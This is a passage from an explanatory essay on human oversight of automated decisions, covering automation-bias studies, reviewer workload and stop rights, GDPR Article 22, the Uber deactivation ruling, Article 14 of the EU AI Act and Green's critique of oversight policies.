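The experiment made that role very difficult, however. Participants saw only the facts that the algorithm had already used, so nothing on the screen revealed when a student had done far better than her profile suggested. Nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. Zalando's category managers, by contrast, can have information that the software lacks, and some of their overrides raised profit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against asking people to second-guess software when they have no additional information, but much weaker evidence against overrides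 by people with their own sources.

The two experiments' accuracy results seem to conflict because the experiments compare different things. In the first, people who rejected the model had to rely on their own forecasts, which were worse. In the second, everybody received an equally good recommendation, so the results showed only the harm from adjusting it. Suppose a model is wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, people alone by 22, and people who adjust the model by 18.1. If 32 percent use a model they can't change and the rest forecast alone, the average error is about 20.6. If 76 percent use the adjustable model, the average error falls to 19.0, even though adjustments make the model's forecasts worse on average. A firm that can require people to use the software doesn't benefit from this increase in use.

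*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI working together performed worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations did better when people alone outperformed the AI, probably because they could then tell when to ignore it.

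A firm can't decide from this average alone whether to keep a reviewer, because the average barely reflects the value of preventing a rare disaster. But a firm that keeps a reviewer to prevent such disasters needs evidence that she would recognise one.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers can form their own view more easily if the software doesn't show them its answer first. In Catalonia, prison staff first see an estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend, produced by a tool called RisCanvi, and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with the tool 96.8 percent of the time, although only 18 percent of its warnings prove correct.

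Staff who confirm almost all of the tool's results can't add much to them. But the second figure doesn't prove that staff should disagree more often. If 6 percent of all prisoners reoffended, a group in which 18 percent did would be three times as risky as average, and the tool would be useful.

The same paper describes two experiments in which participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before deciding. The EDPS paper cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience.

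In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. Their 199 participants had to choose ingredients to replace in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Compared with showing the advice and an explanation at once, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice but didn't eliminate the problem. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

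In a firm, deciding before seeing the software's answer takes nearly as much staff time as having no software. If the shop's clerks needed five minutes to decide a refund from scratch, a day's 10,000 decisions would take 833 hours. The method is practical for a small number of serious decisions, or for a sample of ordinary ones. It works less well if clerks know they can enter anything, look at the software's answer and change theirs to match. The shop can detect this by comparing their first and final answers.

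### Keeping reviewers attentive

People also lose interest in checking. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists checked how an AI system had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades, or to learn where the AI was weak and look for mistakes there.

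The workshops were small and collected people's experiences, so they don't show which approach caught the most errors. But the participants' preference for checking borderline cases fits the arithmetic in the refund example. It also has the same weakness, since reviewers would miss an answer that the AI had confidently but wrongly given full marks.

Airports have a method for keeping people alert when real errors are rare. The EDPS paper describes Threat Image Projection, which adds images of fictional threats to X-ray scans at unpredictable moments. The screener learns immediately whether she has found or missed one, so she gets regular practice at recognising threats she might otherwise never see in her career. The method tests only the threats its designers thought to include, so they have to keep adding new ones.

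Reviewers may also work better if they keep part of the decision. For *Safeguarding worker psychosocial well-being in the age of AI* (2025), Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues had 102 participants look for errors on a simulated manufacturing line with different degrees of AI support. Partly automating the decision made the work more meaningful and participants more motivated, but these benefits declined when automation went beyond a certain point. The researchers recommend systems in which employees confirm or override each of the AI's proposals.

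This is a good argument about working conditions, but it doesn't establish that having staff confirm or override a system's proposals is a reliable safeguard. The RisCanvi staff work with this kind of system. A motivated employee may read more carefully, but she still needs something to compare the proposal with and enough time to compare them.

### Stopping the system and practising without it

Reviewing decisions one by one is slow when a fault affects hundreds of them. If the shop discovers the outdated warranty rule at noon, a clerk should be able to stop the software instead of spending the afternoon correcting refusals while it produces more.

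The decision to stop has to come before anybody is sure. Suppose that stopping the refund software for two hours costs 4,000 euros in delays and overtime, while a real fault would do 20,000 euros of harm in that time. Stopping pays if the probability of a real fault is above

4,000 / 20,000 = 20 percent.

If a clerk stops the software whenever she thinks the probability of a fault is just over 20 percent, almost four out of five stops will be false alarms, but stopping is still the right decision. If a manager criticises each false alarm, clerks will soon wait for proof before they act. The EDPS checklist therefore recommends a formal right to halt the whole system over a suspected fault, "without risk of reprisal". The operators at ENEOS who phoned to ask whether they might stop the AI had a switch to do so but did not feel free to use it.

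The calculation also depends on whether staff can do the work without the software. If clerks can process urgent refunds by hand, a two-hour stop may cost 4,000 euros. If nobody remembers how, it might cost 15,000, and a clerk should stop the software only when she is at least 75 percent sure. Stopping the software therefore becomes harder to justify as staff lose the ability to do the work by hand.

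Regular practice limits the loss of people's ability to decide without the software. The EDPS checklist recommends periodically testing how operators decide without it and rotating them between tasks. The shop could give its clerks 50 randomly chosen refund requests a day without showing them the software's answers. At five minutes each, this would take 4.2 hours, the same time as checking 500 finished decisions.

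The 50 cases would contain only about one error, so the shop would need far longer to estimate the software's error rate. But the clerks would practise the whole task on ordinary cases without being influenced by the software's answers, and the shop would learn how often the clerks and the software disagree. Someone else has to decide who was right, because a disagreement may only show that the clerk has lost some of her skill.

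Practice is easy to postpone because missing one day does no visible harm. Managers are most likely to cancel it in busy periods, and after a year of cancellations, only an annual exercise with simple cases may remain. A firm can guard against this by counting practice as part of the normal workload, so that it has to hire enough people to cover the time.

### What a reviewer needs

The two EDPS documents describe in detail what a person needs in order to review automated decisions. The EDPS paper uses four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024), which overlap with the four conditions of control but also require that the reviewer wants to do the job properly. The checklist turns these conditions into working arrangements. Together the documents ask for:

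- knowledge of the subject, and training that includes cases in which the software failed
- the reasons and evidence behind each decision, in plain language
- a maximum workload for each shift, with no other tasks during the review
- written authority to override a decision and to stop the system
- a way to settle disagreements with another reviewer or with software that reports high confidence
- protection from blame, so that a failure leads to a search for its causes and not for a culprit

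The checklist also recommends displaying the software's confidence in each decision. This helps a clerk choose which cases to study, but it could make the warranty problem worse. If she sees "99 percent certain" next to a wrong refusal, she has another reason to accept it. A link to the current warranty terms would help her more, because she could check the decision against something the software didn't produce.

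Explanations can also mislead. The EDPS paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made the clinicians' choices significantly less accurate.

Employees often lose authority over automated decisions because of management rather than the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override its choice, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia, employees were supposed to review the automated debt notices of the Robodebt welfare scheme. But targets rewarded them for the number of notices they issued, and many processed notices without proper review.

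A reviewer with enough time, knowledge and authority can still fail to protect the people affected. In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, around 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests first. A firm that wants reviewers to protect customers therefore has to make this part of their job and stop rewarding them for putting the company first.

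The EDPS wrote the checklist for self-assessment and doesn't present it as a test of legal compliance. It also gives no evidence that organisations that tick more boxes catch more errors. Planting errors is among the most valuable items on the list because it shows whether an organisation catches them.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the Uber drivers

European law has had rules on automated decisions for years. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision if two conditions are both true:

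1. The decision rests solely on automated processing.
2. It has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

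The word "solely" gives firms a reason to add a reviewer, because the article doesn't cover decisions with real human involvement. If any involvement counted, a firm could avoid the article by having a clerk press "accept" 2,000 times a day. According to *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, the European Data Protection Board has consistently required meaningful involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

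The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had taken part in the decisions. The court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. The decisions also had a significant effect, because drivers who lost access to the app lost their income from it.

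The ruling matters because the court examined what the employees did, not just whether Uber had assigned them to the cases. It also held against Uber its inability to prove that their work was real. A firm in the same position would want records of its reviewers' work, but these can't prove good judgement, since a reviewer can spend five minutes on a case and still accept the software's mistake.

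Britain has written a similar test into its own version of the GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which makes it harder to pass off a token human review as a human decision. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The same reform, however, gives organisations less need to disguise automated decisions, because it lets them make more kinds of significant decision automatically, provided that people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention.

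### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include recruiting workers and assessing whether somebody should get credit. The EU has postponed these duties, which now start to apply in December 2027.

As DLA Piper summarises the article, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output. They must also be able to ignore or override the output and interrupt the system. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

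These requirements closely match three of the four conditions of control: noticing an error, understanding it and having the authority to change it. The fourth, time, appears only indirectly, as part of the support a reviewer needs. A firm could buy a system with a good override button, train its staff and still give them only ten seconds for each case. A regulator could argue that this isn't effective oversight, but the argument would be easier to make if the law mentioned workload, as the EDPS checklist does.

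The developer's and employer's duties also depend on each other. A developer can provide a stop button and records, but only the employer decides how many cases a clerk must finish. DLA Piper therefore advises buyers to ask who may pause the system, how quickly they can do so, and whether it records the reasons for each override. It also suggests planning to retrain reviewers when the supplier updates the software, since those who learned the old version's weaknesses may look for errors in the wrong places.

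These rules mostly don't cover journalism. A newspaper that lets software arrange its front page or write an earnings report isn't making a significant decision about an individual reader, and neither use is normally high-risk. Article 50(4) applies to some AI-written text, but only requires that it be labelled.

Rules on automated decisions about individuals also don't cover much of production. Zalando's discounts and Ford's connector checks, for example, don't decide anything about a particular person. The AI Act can apply to a plant if the AI manages workers or is a safety component of certain products or infrastructure, but it probably doesn't apply to software that only reduces steam use.

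These rules cover some customer service decisions, such as refusing credit, but wrongly refusing a refund for a pair of headphones is unlikely to count as having a significant effect. In Spain, customers' right to reach a person helps in such smaller cases. The gap is reasonable for any one refund, but the rules are based on the effect on each person rather than the total. If a company wrongly refuses 200 refunds of 30 euros a day, the refusals add up to more than 2 million euros a year.

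### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make things worse, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review before they begin.

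The refund example supports part of his case. If a shop's software gets 2,000 of its 10,000 daily decisions wrong, clerks who check every decision and catch 80 percent of the errors still leave 400, and the checking takes 83 hours of work a day. Better software that makes 200 errors would leave half as many without any review. Under a rule that only requires clerks to be present, the worse arrangement would count as the safer one. Robodebt is a real example of how little a formal reviewer can protect people from a bad system.

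The EDPS paper accepts much of this and warns that relying on human operators can legitimise defective systems. The checklist adds that a system that often needs human intervention to avoid harm should not be used until it is fixed.

The best reply to Green is that approval in advance can't replace people who watch the system afterwards. The shop's software could pass a careful public review in January and start refusing valid claims in June, when the warranty changes. Somebody then has to find the errors, compensate the customers and stop the software. A regulator would also need the reviewers' results as evidence to withdraw its approval. If a law dropped human review because reviewers often fail, faulty systems would stay in use and fewer people could discover the faults.

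The EDPS paper describes a proposal by Laux (2023) to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes fail, an approach he calls "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would have to justify their systems, rotate the people who supervise them, involve several people in important judgements and publish tests of how well the oversight works. People affected could challenge the result in court.

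This answers the claim that human review is useless, but Green's point about rules that require only a person's presence still stands. A firm that has dismissed its clerks and built its business around the software will also be reluctant to withdraw it, whatever the tests show. A rule could reduce this problem by setting the limit beforehand. The shop might have to stop automatic refusals if its random sample implied an error rate above 4 percent, or if its clerks caught fewer than 70 percent of the planted errors. The manager would then have to justify restarting the software, rather than a clerk having to justify stopping it.
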